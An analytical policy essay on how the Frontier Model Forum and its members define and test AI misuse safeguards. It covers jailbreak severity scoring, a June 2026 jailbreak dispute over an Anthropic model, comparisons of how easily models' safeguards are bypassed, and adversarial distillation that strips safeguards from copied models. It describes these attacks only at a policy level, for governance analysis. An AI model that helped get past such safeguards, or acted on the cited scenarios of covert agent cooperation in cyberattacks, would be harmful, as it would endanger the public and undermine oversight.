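Capability limitation would be the most thorough approach if it worked, because a model can't reveal knowledge it doesn't have. But knowledge of pathogens also helps people develop vaccines, and removing all of it would make the model much less useful in medicine. Researchers are also trying to build specialised models that lack dangerous knowledge, or to make a trained model "unlearn" it. The Forum considers the effectiveness of both methods uncertain, and reports that developers rely more on measures they can apply after deployment.

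Making a classifier stricter catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones. If a model receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, a strict classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. A looser classifier that catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.1% would let through 15 more dangerous requests but block about 9,000 fewer harmless ones. Which classifier is adequate depends on how much damage those 15 requests could do. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index meant to cover both errors by measuring how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

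In its list, the Forum says that developers should combine data filtering with other measures, so a firm that relied on filtered training data alone could not claim the Forum's support. The Forum is less firm about layers of protection in general, which it says developers "typically" use. A month later, it published *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, an issue brief that classifies safeguards against biological misuse.

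### How developers test safeguards

In the June 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum says it is important for developers to verify that safeguards reduce risk to acceptable levels under realistic conditions. It describes testing safeguards individually and all together. Testing one safeguard, for example by measuring what share of dangerous requests a classifier catches, makes faults easy to locate but gives little information about the whole system. Two safeguards that each stop 90% of dangerous requests will together let through 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they fail on the same requests.

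To test the whole system, a developer can use its own safety team, which knows the model well but may share the organisation's blind spots. It can also hire outside specialists, give academics privileged access, or pay members of the public who report weaknesses. Many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have. This is sensible because a safeguard that withstands these testers will probably withstand attackers with the same access or less. Developers may also keep measuring safeguards after release, since attackers learn and a safeguard can weaken even if nobody changes it.

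Some developers have begun to estimate the remaining risk by combining data on the effort it takes to get around the safeguards with experts' estimates of how many attackers there are, what resources they have and how long they would keep trying. By varying each figure in turn, they can see which ones affect the result most. Some also write up the argument as a "safety case", a format from other industries that links each claim about safety to evidence and assumptions. The Forum's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 4, in which the firm explained why it considered the remaining risk low enough and what it had to do to keep the safeguards effective.

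A developer that did all this would have a fairly good idea of how well its safeguards worked. But the Forum gives no figure for how low the risk must be before deployment, and leaves that threshold to each developer's judgement.

### The same list with different results

Suppose Northgate has a rival, Eastbrook, and both firms use all five classes of safeguard. They filter their training data and support the screening of DNA orders. A dangerous request to either firm's model must get past refusal training, a classifier and a check on the user's account. The table shows the share of dangerous requests that each safeguard lets through.

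| Safeguard | Northgate | Eastbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 10% | 50% |
| Classifier | 10% | 60% |
| Account check | 20% | 90% |
| All three, if they fail independently | 0.2% | 27% |

Of every 1,000 dangerous requests, 2 succeed at Northgate and 270 at Eastbrook, yet both firms can truthfully report that they use several layers of protection that cover all five of the Forum's classes. If Northgate's safeguards tend to fail on the same requests, as many as 100 could succeed there instead of 2.

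A safety framework could close this gap by setting a numerical limit, such as a maximum share of successful attacks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's comparison of developers, found that the fuller frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". It also found that some lacked truly independent audits or left it unclear who makes decisions.

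*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, also notes that nobody has agreed which safeguards should match which level of risk. It proposes that government agencies set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has the required equipment, but Northgate and Eastbrook would both pass an inspection that only checked for a classifier. The agencies would therefore have to specify how well each safeguard must perform and revise those requirements as attackers improved.

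### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a disagreement about a single jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw a model from the public. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the model, even inside the United States. Anthropic then cut off all public access. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

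Anthropic described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Even if that description was accurate, the government could have had reason to worry, because a jailbreak that works for only one task is dangerous if the task is dangerous enough. The two sides had no common way to weigh how narrow the jailbreak was against how much harm it could do.

The government had lifted the controls by 1 July. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the episode showed that the industry had no consistent approach to jailbreaks. Anthropic was working on a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. All four companies belong to the Forum, and Amazon's researchers had been among those who jailbroke the model.

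Anthropic then published an early draft of the scale, along with a detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop. The list sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block all "prohibited" uses, such as making ransomware. For now, they should also block "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses. They should allow many "low-risk" requests and all benign ones, such as fixing a known flaw. In practice, they also block some harmless requests, because Anthropic set a wider safety margin than it had for earlier models.

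This list is more useful to outsiders than the Forum's five classes, because it lets them compare what the classifiers do with what Anthropic intends. It doesn't include an acceptable failure rate, though. One of its limits will also permit more as other widely available models improve, because Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that those models can't find.

### How to score a jailbreak

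In Anthropic's draft, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

| Axis | What the assessor considers | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing beyond those tools | Expert-level results, or a large saving of experts' time |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works for | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
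| Ease of weaponisation | How little work and skill an attacker needs to use it | A great deal of skill | Very little skill |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain it | Months of specialist work, or a secret that a trusted person keeps | Already public |

The total determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

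A jailbreak that is already public, works for many kinds of attack, requires almost no skill and gives expert-level results would get the highest score on every axis. The highest totals fall into CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK's account of the draft. But if another company's widely available model gives the same results without a jailbreak, the capability gain is zero. Under Anthropic's rules, the assessor then stops and records CJS-0, whatever the other three scores would have been. Two assessors who disagree only about which existing tools to count could therefore be four levels apart.

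Anthropic illustrates the same effect with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. The score is a reasonable measure of danger, but the safeguard fails just as completely in both cases, so a low score does not show that a safeguard is adequate. Like other moving baselines, the scale could also let each developer report a low score while the total danger grew.

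Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. If each point tripled it, three points would make a jailbreak 27 times as dangerous. But a sum also gives a point on one axis the same weight as a point on any other. A jailbreak with scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0, in the order of the table, has the same total as one with 1, 1, 2 and 1, although the first gives attackers much more that they didn't already have. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting assessors raise the final level when the formula seems to underestimate the risk, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

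The Forum made its own proposal in the autumn. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November that the proposal would grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Ferreira compared it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

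### Whether a number makes "severe" any clearer

A numerical scale with four separate scores improves on the Forum's earlier wording in one respect, because it lets people find out where they disagree. The Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief built its core threshold around whether a model "significantly" helps non-experts, and two people who disagreed about that word had little more to discuss. With the scale, Anthropic could have pointed to a low score for breadth in June, and officials could have replied with a high score for capability gain. They might not have agreed on the total, but they would have known which facts to look for.

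The scores still depend on how assessors interpret the wording of the criteria. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it gives expert-level results or "significantly accelerates domain experts, with severe consequences if misused". An assessor must already know what "significantly" and "severe" mean to measure severity. Precise-looking totals could easily hide this, especially from readers who see only the final level.

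Other scales also measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects, because it treats a method that works on ten models as more dangerous than one that works on a single model. A jailbreak that unlocked an exceptional ability in one model would score low on that measure but could score very high on Anthropic's. If the industry agreed on one scale, firms would at least stop choosing whichever gave them the more comfortable result.

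The Forum's planned test of whether assessors reach similar ratings will be most informative if some of the assessors don't work for the developers. Employees of member firms may give similar ratings because they share assumptions about what counts as an existing tool.

### Who assigns the score

Anthropic does not name an assessor in its draft. Outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic reviews them. Anthropic is therefore likely to be the first to judge how badly its own safeguard failed.

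Anthropic did include one protection against leniency. An assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it, so a firm that wanted a low result would have to choose low scores on the axes. Capability gain offers the most opportunity for this, since a zero there ends the process.

Researchers who disagree with a developer have little leverage. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that developers listen to outside findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update safeguards, and don't guarantee any action. Adam Gleave, one of its authors, leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He has an interest in giving outside testers more influence, but he also has better contacts than most of them, so a researcher without his standing probably fares worse. The article names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier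 developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

A researcher who can't persuade a developer to act on a jailbreak can publish it. But Anthropic's draft gives a public technique the full score for discoverability, so publication could raise the jailbreak's rating partly by making the problem worse. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the weaknesses that member firms tell one another about. This helps developers learn from one another's failures, but it gives outside researchers no say in the rating.

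Governments can overrule a developer, as the Commerce Department did in June, without clarifying what "severe" means. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but was not releasing it publicly. A researcher can't use an unpublished framework to show that a developer's score is wrong.

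### FAR.AI's minimal standard

FAR.AI took a different approach in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's could be bypassed at low cost.

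The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is a better guide to its adequacy than the severity of one jailbreak, which reflects only what happens after the safeguard fails. Measuring effort also allows comparison between firms that describe their safeguards in different terms. Three of the four developers belong to the Forum, and Google had access to the same list of safeguards as Anthropic and OpenAI.

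Forum members' safeguards still differed in the next generation of models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026, it was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, about a fourfold difference on the same test. Gray Swan used its own tests, so these figures don't show whether Google's safeguards had improved since FAR.AI's study.

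FAR.AI published its results alongside the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it built entirely from defences that developers already use in their products. The Forum's June 2025 report also drew on what developers were doing, but it listed those practices as options, while FAR.AI made them a minimum that a developer can fail to meet. A developer would find it hard to call the standard impractical when its competitors already use every defence in it.

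Because the standard is based on developers' current defences, meeting it shows only that a developer has matched existing practice. If every developer lacks some necessary defence, the standard will lack it too. Falling below the standard is still good evidence that a developer's safeguards are inadequate, since its competitors have shown that it could do more.

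## Whether developers, lawmakers and standards bodies use the Forum's meanings

A Forum definition doesn't settle a term's meaning until other people use it, and a citation is only weak evidence that they do. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of developers' frameworks, links to the Forum's brief on components as a resource, presumably because METR thinks it is worth reading. Hong and colleagues cited the Forum only to support the claim that consensus is lacking.

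Borrowed wording is better evidence, as long as the Forum used the words first. Changed conduct would be better still, for example if Northgate held back a model because the Forum's definition of a safeguard evaluation ruled out a test Northgate had always relied on.

### Members' thresholds since May 2025

The Forum called for harmonised practice in April 2025 and printed its members' biological thresholds side by side in May. If members responded, their later wordings should be more alike. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the wordings of 12 developers as of December 2025, and Anthropic has since published a newer wording.

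| Member firm | Date of the later wording | Change since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | December 2025 | None |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Keeps "significantly help" and people with a basic technical background; states no baseline beside this threshold |
| Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Drops "significantly"; widens the group of people; adds a baseline |
| Meta | December 2025 | None |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | None |
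| OpenAI | December 2025 | None |

OpenAI's framework dates from 15 April 2025, four weeks before the Forum's brief, so the brief can't be the reason the two agree.

Google DeepMind made the largest change. Its old threshold covered models that could "significantly assist" a "low-resourced actor". A model now reaches the threshold if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This brings Google DeepMind closer to the Forum's core threshold, which also requires a comparison. But Google DeepMind still defines the actors by their resources rather than their expertise, and it has dropped the word central to the Forum's definition.

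The new wording also bears on whether to measure uplift per attacker or in total, which the Forum left open in February 2026. Expected harm can include many small gains as well as one large one, so a member had gone further than the Forum on this question.

Members still have no common baseline. Three of them stated one in May 2025, all different, and Google DeepMind has added a fourth, which includes no generative AI. In practice, it is probably close to OpenAI's, since few people had access to a capable chatbot in 2021. The Forum can't take much credit for this partial convergence, because it had left the choice of baseline open. Anthropic has added a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, for which it compares a new model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Unlike Google DeepMind's, that baseline includes some generative AI.

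The Forum may have overcounted the members with capability thresholds for cyberattacks. It reported that five of its six members had them by January 2026, and Meta was the exception, so the count must include Anthropic. But the Anthropic policy that METR quoted a month earlier listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate, and stated that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". METR therefore described cyber operations as a threat that Anthropic might include in future. METR's reading fits the text better, so the Forum seems to have treated Anthropic's plan to consider a threshold as an actual threshold.

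Members refer to their own policies when they make decisions about particular models. In 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" under its Preparedness Framework. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, more than a year before the Forum's first brief on thresholds.

The Forum has changed its members' conduct in at least one area. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a House subcommittee, states that the Forum had "pioneered novel risk management practices and standards" and that all six members had joined its information-sharing agreement. The agreement is good evidence that the Forum can get competitors to act together. But signing an agreement is different from reading an issue brief and deciding to use a word in a new way.

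### Developers outside the Forum

METR also recorded which elements each of the 12 frameworks contains. Six of the developers belong to the Forum and six do not, which allows a rough comparison.

| Element | Forum members (of 6) | Other developers (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 6 | 3 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities | 6 | 1 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 6 | 3 |
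| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 | 3 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 | 3 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 6 | 5 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 6 | 6 |

Members' policies are clearly more alike than those of non-members, but they may have been alike before the Forum issued guidance. METR found capability thresholds in every policy it studied in August 2024, before the Forum had published anything on what such a policy should contain. Members are also mostly larger firms, with more staff to write long policies.

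xAI uses the word "threshold" for something rather different. It will deploy a model that answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test it developed with SecureBio. This is a real number, which is more than the Forum has offered. But in the Forum's vocabulary, xAI has set a limit for a safeguard evaluation and not for maximal capability, so a very dangerous model that refused 98 of 100 questions would pass.

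Two smaller developers come closer to the Forum's meaning. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, is concerned about a person with "only introductory biology experience", and Magic about a "non-expert malicious actor". Magic is also more exact than the Forum on cyberattacks, since one of its tests is whether a model cuts an expert's cost of finding new software flaws at least tenfold. However, METR had already listed both firms' frameworks in March 2025, two months before the Forum published its biosafety brief, so the firms are unlikely to have taken the idea from the brief.

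In late 2025, METR's index listed Mistral AI and three Chinese developers, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, among the companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments without publishing a framework. These firms had not yet explained their commitments in the Forum's terms or any others.

### Who is copying whom

The Forum drew its core biological threshold largely from its members' frameworks, so a member whose framework agrees with that threshold may just have kept its own wording.

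A small calculation shows how little such agreement proves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 30% belief that the Forum shaped a member's wording. Agreement is 95% likely if the Forum did shape it, and 90% likely if it did not, because the Forum used that member's framework as a source. After seeing the agreement, the observer should believe in the Forum's influence with a probability of

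(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) ≈ 0.31

which is almost exactly where the observer began. A distinctive phrase would be much more informative. If a member used words that only the Forum had used before, and this was 40% likely with influence and 2% likely without it, the probability would rise to about 0.90.

In June 2025 the Forum described two steps, which it called the "enabling capability threshold" and the "acceptable deployment threshold". Neither phrase appears in the members' thresholds that METR quoted six months later, or in Anthropic's July 2026 table of thresholds. Anthropic's policy suggests influence in the other direction, since the company plans to use "advocacy through industry groups" as one way to promote its own recommendations for the industry.

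A third party, most obviously METR, may also have influenced both sides. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and the first edition of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), came out on 29 August 2024, ten weeks before the Forum's brief on components. The Forum has also relied on METR for evidence. When it introduced its technical reports in April 2025, it linked to METR's list to show that 12 developers had published frameworks, and called this "a growing industry consensus". METR's index in turn links to the Forum's brief. A reader of both could easily think that two bodies had independently found a consensus, when both were describing the same company policies. Developers that publish frameworks also do not necessarily agree on what the frameworks should contain, since three of the 12 have no capability thresholds by METR's count.

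METR prints each developer's words under a common heading, so readers can see that Amazon writes "material" where OpenAI writes "meaningful". The Forum condenses such wordings into a single core threshold. If McAdams is right about focal points, the Forum's method should be better at getting firms to converge, because it gives them a single formula. METR's method is more useful to someone who wants to know what a particular firm has promised.

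METR has also written a framework that developers could adapt, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025). It sets a cyber threshold that an AI model reaches if it can solve, with a 50% success rate, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two outsiders applying this threshold to the same test results would probably agree on whether the model had reached it.

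METR had more trouble with biology. Its threshold is a model that "significantly increases the likelihood of success for non-experts", and the Forum's threshold also uses the unclear word "significantly". To make its threshold usable, METR presumes that a model has reached it if the model performs about as well on biological tests as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those models had decided, as a precaution, that the models might have reached equivalent thresholds. All three developers belong to the Forum, so even this rival source depends on the judgement of Forum members. But METR's approach lets outsiders check that judgement, because they can compare test scores without knowing what "significantly" means.

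In its November 2025 update, METR wrote that the model framework did not represent its recommendations "absent regulatory requirements". METR drew the text mainly from the EU's code of practice and, to a lesser extent, from its own comparison and California's law.

### California's "industry-consensus best practices"

A Forum document could gain legal weight through California's AI transparency law, SB 53. Under the law (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), a large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The section does not define industry consensus or name anyone who can declare it. The Forum regularly reports an "emerging consensus" among large developers, so its documents are an obvious place to look for such practices.

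The duty is weaker than it may sound, because a developer only has to describe its approach to incorporating such practices. It could arguably comply by explaining why it had rejected one. It would be hard to use this clause alone to force a firm to adopt the Forum's biosafety threshold.

A developer could give the Forum's words more legal force by adopting them in its published framework. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. Suppose Northgate promises in its framework to publish the information about biological tests that the Forum says should be public. If it then leaves out the type of method it used, it has broken its framework and therefore the law. But if Northgate promises only to act on "significant" uplift as the Forum understands it, a prosecutor would first have to show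 what "significant" means. The law also accepts as a defence that a developer's statements about compliance were reasonable and made in good faith, which is easier to argue when the standard is vague.

The law calls the required document a "frontier AI framework", a term lawmakers may have borrowed from the Forum, which now uses it. But Meta's policy already had that name when METR listed it in March 2025, so the Forum is only one possible source.

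The origin of the requirement to set thresholds is better documented. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments added the requirement to SB 53 on the recommendation of a state working group. GovAI describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers can therefore adopt developers' ideas without getting them through the Forum.

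California law sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic harm than the Forum does. It counts certain incidents as catastrophic if they kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, while the Forum mentions damage in the tens of billions. If a model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and caused $5 billion in damage, the attack would be catastrophic under California law but would fall below the Forum's figure.

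Official definitions may be slow to change. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) reports that earlier drafts let the state's Attorney General make rules about some of the law's definitions. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them. This leaves more time for unofficial interpretations to become established.

Developers can also keep legal definitions separate from their own. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the term's plain meaning, and addresses statutory definitions such as California's in separate documents.

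### The European code of practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models, never mentions the Forum but does leave room for industry practice.

The glossary defines "best practice" as the way that providers of such models accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risks at a given time. A Forum report could be good evidence of what six of those providers accept. But signatories often have to meet the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If the Forum persuaded every provider to accept a two-week attack as the proper test of a safeguard, that test would become best practice. A signatory that ran only that test could still fall short wherever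 the code requires the state of the art.

The code often requires only "appropriate" measures, which can include best practices if they suit the risk. A firm could cite the Forum's report on mitigations to show that other developers accept classifiers as a safeguard, but it would still have to show that its own classifier was robust against attack.

The chapter by Samwald and colleagues cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft as an example of guidance that firms can use to explain their security. It introduces the report with "such as", so firms could also use the Forum's 2024 brief on security practices. However, signatories must interpret the chapter in accordance with guidance from the EU's AI Office. If the AI Office and the Forum defined "evaluation" differently, signatories would have to use the AI Office's definition.

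The code also defines outside testing more strictly than the Forum does. An "independent external" evaluator cannot depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. The Forum's own report on third-party assessments, published less than a month later, still allowed "internal assessors" in some cases. The code also normally gives developers no more than 30 business days to delay outside evaluators who want to publish findings from testing a released model. The Forum left the question of publishing findings for future work.

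At least one Forum member has adopted the European code's list of risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules. The framework covers the four risks that every signatory to the code must assess: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and it could have left manipulation out of the new document if it had followed only the Forum's three domains. The code therefore seems to have changed what a Forum member documents, which is stronger evidence of uptake than there is for any of the Forum's own definitions.

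### Comments to American agencies

The Forum has also tried to influence official texts directly. It joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024 and has since published five comments to the US government.

| Date | Subject of the comment |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | A draft report on managing misuse of powerful models, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
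| December 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute's questions about chemical and biological AI models |
| March 2025 | A request for ideas for the government's AI Action Plan |
| September 2025 | NIST's outline of a draft standard for testing and evaluating AI |
| March 2026 | Questions about the security of AI agents, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

These comments are evidence that the Forum tried to influence how others use these terms, but not that anyone adopted its meanings. Three answered requests for information, to which many organisations can send similar suggestions before an agency has proposed any wording. If the agency later used a phrase the Forum liked, it would be hard to tell where the phrase came from.

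The two comments on NIST's drafts allow a better test. If a definition was missing from the draft but appeared in both the Forum's comment and the final text, that would be reasonable evidence of influence, especially if no other commenter had proposed it. The Forum lists its comments but does not report that NIST adopted any of its definitions. The testing standard is the more important of the two, because a definition included in it might count as part of a national standard under California's law. Developers would then have to explain how they incorporate it.

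## Member-only governance and the risk of capture

If a federal agency took a definition from the Forum, it would be relying on a text that six AI developers control. The Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the American tax category for business leagues such as chambers of commerce and trade associations. The Forum says on its *Our mission* page that it provides "public benefits related to AI safety and security". Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board.

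According to the Forum's tax return for its first year, which ended in June 2024 (copy on the data site Siviq), each voting member could appoint one director, and membership dues supplied $2,000,000 of the $2,001,096 in revenue. The Forum took in $3 million the following year. If its six members paid equal shares, each paid $500,000. That sum is trivial for Google or Microsoft, but the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if one member left. A member that disliked a draft could therefore put real pressure on the staff by threatening to leave, though none is known to have done so.

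In the same return, the Forum counted four of its five voting directors as "independent". The five were its executive director, Chris Meserole, and one representative each from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For tax purposes, a director's independence depends largely on whether the organisation pays them or does business with them. Meserole drew a salary from the Forum, so the independent directors were presumably the four who worked for member firms. The company directors averaged one hour a week on the role, so they probably didn't write the briefs themselves.

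Most of the Frontier Model Forum's current directors work in policy or public affairs. Its December 2025 annual report lists Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft's director was its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's came from its cloud business. People in these jobs may care deeply about safety, but they also explain and defend their employers' positions to governments, so they would quickly notice a definition that could embarrass their firm.

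To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. An early version of the Forum's *Membership* page also listed safety criteria. An applicant had to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for managing those risks. It needed review processes that could delay or suspend a release, and it had to support research that included third-party evaluations. It also had to take part in the Forum's activities and support it financially for at least three years.

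A reckless developer would have trouble meeting these criteria, so membership requires more than payment. But the requirement to build or deploy frontier models excludes universities, civil society groups and almost everyone else who might suffer if a developer's safeguards failed.

### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can advise the Frontier Model Forum. For its May 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, the Forum held discussions with people from academia, industry and government. It doesn't name them in the brief or report whether any disagreed with the result.

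Non-members can also comment by email on the new system for rating jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and use those it finds relevant. It hasn't promised to publish the comments or explain why it rejects any.

Member firms had already shaped the system by the time outsiders could comment. Its four categories almost exactly match the axes in a draft that Anthropic, a member, had published earlier, so that draft was probably the starting point for the scale that others will use to judge Anthropic's safeguards. However, Anthropic had invited criticism of the draft from academia, civil society and government.

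### The advisory board

The founders originally planned a more formal role for outsiders. At its launch in July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum promised to set up an advisory board "over the coming months" to "help guide its strategy and priorities". It repeated the promise and timetable that October in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

The wording had become weaker by 2024, when the Frontier Model Forum wrote on its "about" page that its work "will also be informed by" a global advisory board of leaders from fields including academia and civil society. A board that informs an organisation's work has less influence than one that guides its strategy. By September 2026, the page no longer mentioned the advisory board, only the executive director and the operating board.

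The deletion alone doesn't show that the advisory board never sat, because the Forum could have appointed one and later disbanded it. However, the Forum's news list mentions no appointments to an advisory board, though it includes grants, new members and the Forum's entry into a government consortium. Its annual report names its directors, the supporters of its research fund and even the ten panellists at an event in Paris, but no advisers.

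There is no known record of the advisory board having any members or holding a meeting. It may have met privately, but a secret board would have done little to reassure the public.

### Three forms of capture

Capture here means bending a rule, or its meaning, towards the interests of those it should restrain. The term usually describes a public agency that comes to serve the industry it regulates. The Forum's members have controlled it from the start, so they can't capture it in that sense, but they could bend the meaning of the promises they have made to everyone else.

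To show capture, a critic would need evidence that a text favours the members and that a body without their interests would have written it differently. The members' control over the text isn't enough, since they could use it to write strict definitions. The table separates three forms that capture could take.

| Form | How it would help members | Evidence that would show it | Innocent explanation |
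|---|---|---|---|
| Weak wording | Firms can keep a loosely worded promise cheaply | Members block a workable, stricter wording without a good technical reason | Nobody knows enough to be exact |
| Choice of topics | The Forum works on problems that hurt members and neglects those that would be costly for them to fix | Serious but costly problems stay off its list for years | It has a small staff and a narrow mission |
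| Control of information | Outsiders judge members by facts that members have selected | Members hold back unfavourable results and release favourable ones | Publication would help attackers |

The way a group makes decisions can also produce weak wording, even if no member wants to mislead the public. Suppose six firms are choosing how large a gain in novices' success counts as "significant". Their preferred triggers are 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percentage points, where a lower trigger is stricter, and no firm will accept a trigger stricter than its own. If four votes are enough, the firms could agree on 15 points. If all six must agree, the strictest trigger they can adopt is 25. They could also write "significant" without a number, which every firm can accept without changing anything. The Forum hasn't disclosed its voting rule, but it often describes its positions as a consensus, which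 suggests something closer to unanimity.

### The decision to leave "significant" undefined

The Forum has twice acknowledged that "significant" uplift is an ambiguous term, but it has not resolved the ambiguity. This can look like capture, because members benefit from a term that each can apply as it likes.

However, METR sells no models and still used "significantly" in its draft threshold for biology, so the word is weak evidence of capture. The laboratory trial of novices also showed how hard uplift is to measure.

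Elsewhere in its draft, METR tied "significant" to the test scores of named models. It did this six months before the Forum's cyber report, so the Forum had an example of how to be more precise. The Forum may have had good technical reasons for not following it, but it didn't discuss them in the report's passage on "significant" uplift.

Another sign of capture would be choices that consistently favour developers. Several of the Forum's choices do, including its comparison with existing tools and its stopping rule, which covers only public deployment. Others go against developers' interests. The Forum allows saved time to count as uplift, and at one point it extended its threshold for automated cyberattacks to models that automate only part of an attack.

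This mixed record makes deliberate leniency less likely. The narrower stopping rule is more likely to reflect capture than the word "significant" is, because no gap in the science required the Forum to limit the rule to public releases. Early drafts could settle the matter if they showed that a member had blocked a stricter wording. The Forum reported in its tax return that it keeps minutes of board meetings, but it doesn't publish drafts or minutes with its briefs.

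### Distillation, where safety and profit agree

Ten days after its cyber report, the Forum published *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026), a brief on a problem that directly threatens its members' business. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The brief deals with people who copy a developer's model this way, often in breach of its terms of use.

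The Forum describes several methods. An attacker can have the teacher solve many difficult problems and write out its reasoning, then train the student on the transcripts. An attacker can also ask the teacher to criticise reasoning, or to mark another model's answers and explain the marks. The Forum admits that these methods all have harmless uses too, which makes the attacks hard to detect.

The safety argument is that the student can learn the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. A copy might be nearly as good at writing code for cyberattacks but have little of the training that made the original refuse. This concern is sound, but a company that spends heavily on a model also loses business if a rival can copy it cheaply. The Forum doesn't mention this commercial interest in the brief.

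Either concern could have led the Forum to write about this topic, so the choice of topic doesn't show which one did. Cases where the two concerns would lead to different definitions are more useful, because they show which concern the Forum follows.

| Case | Danger to the public | Commercial loss to the original developer | Label under the Forum's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival copies a closed model without permission and adds no safeguards | High | High | Adversarial |
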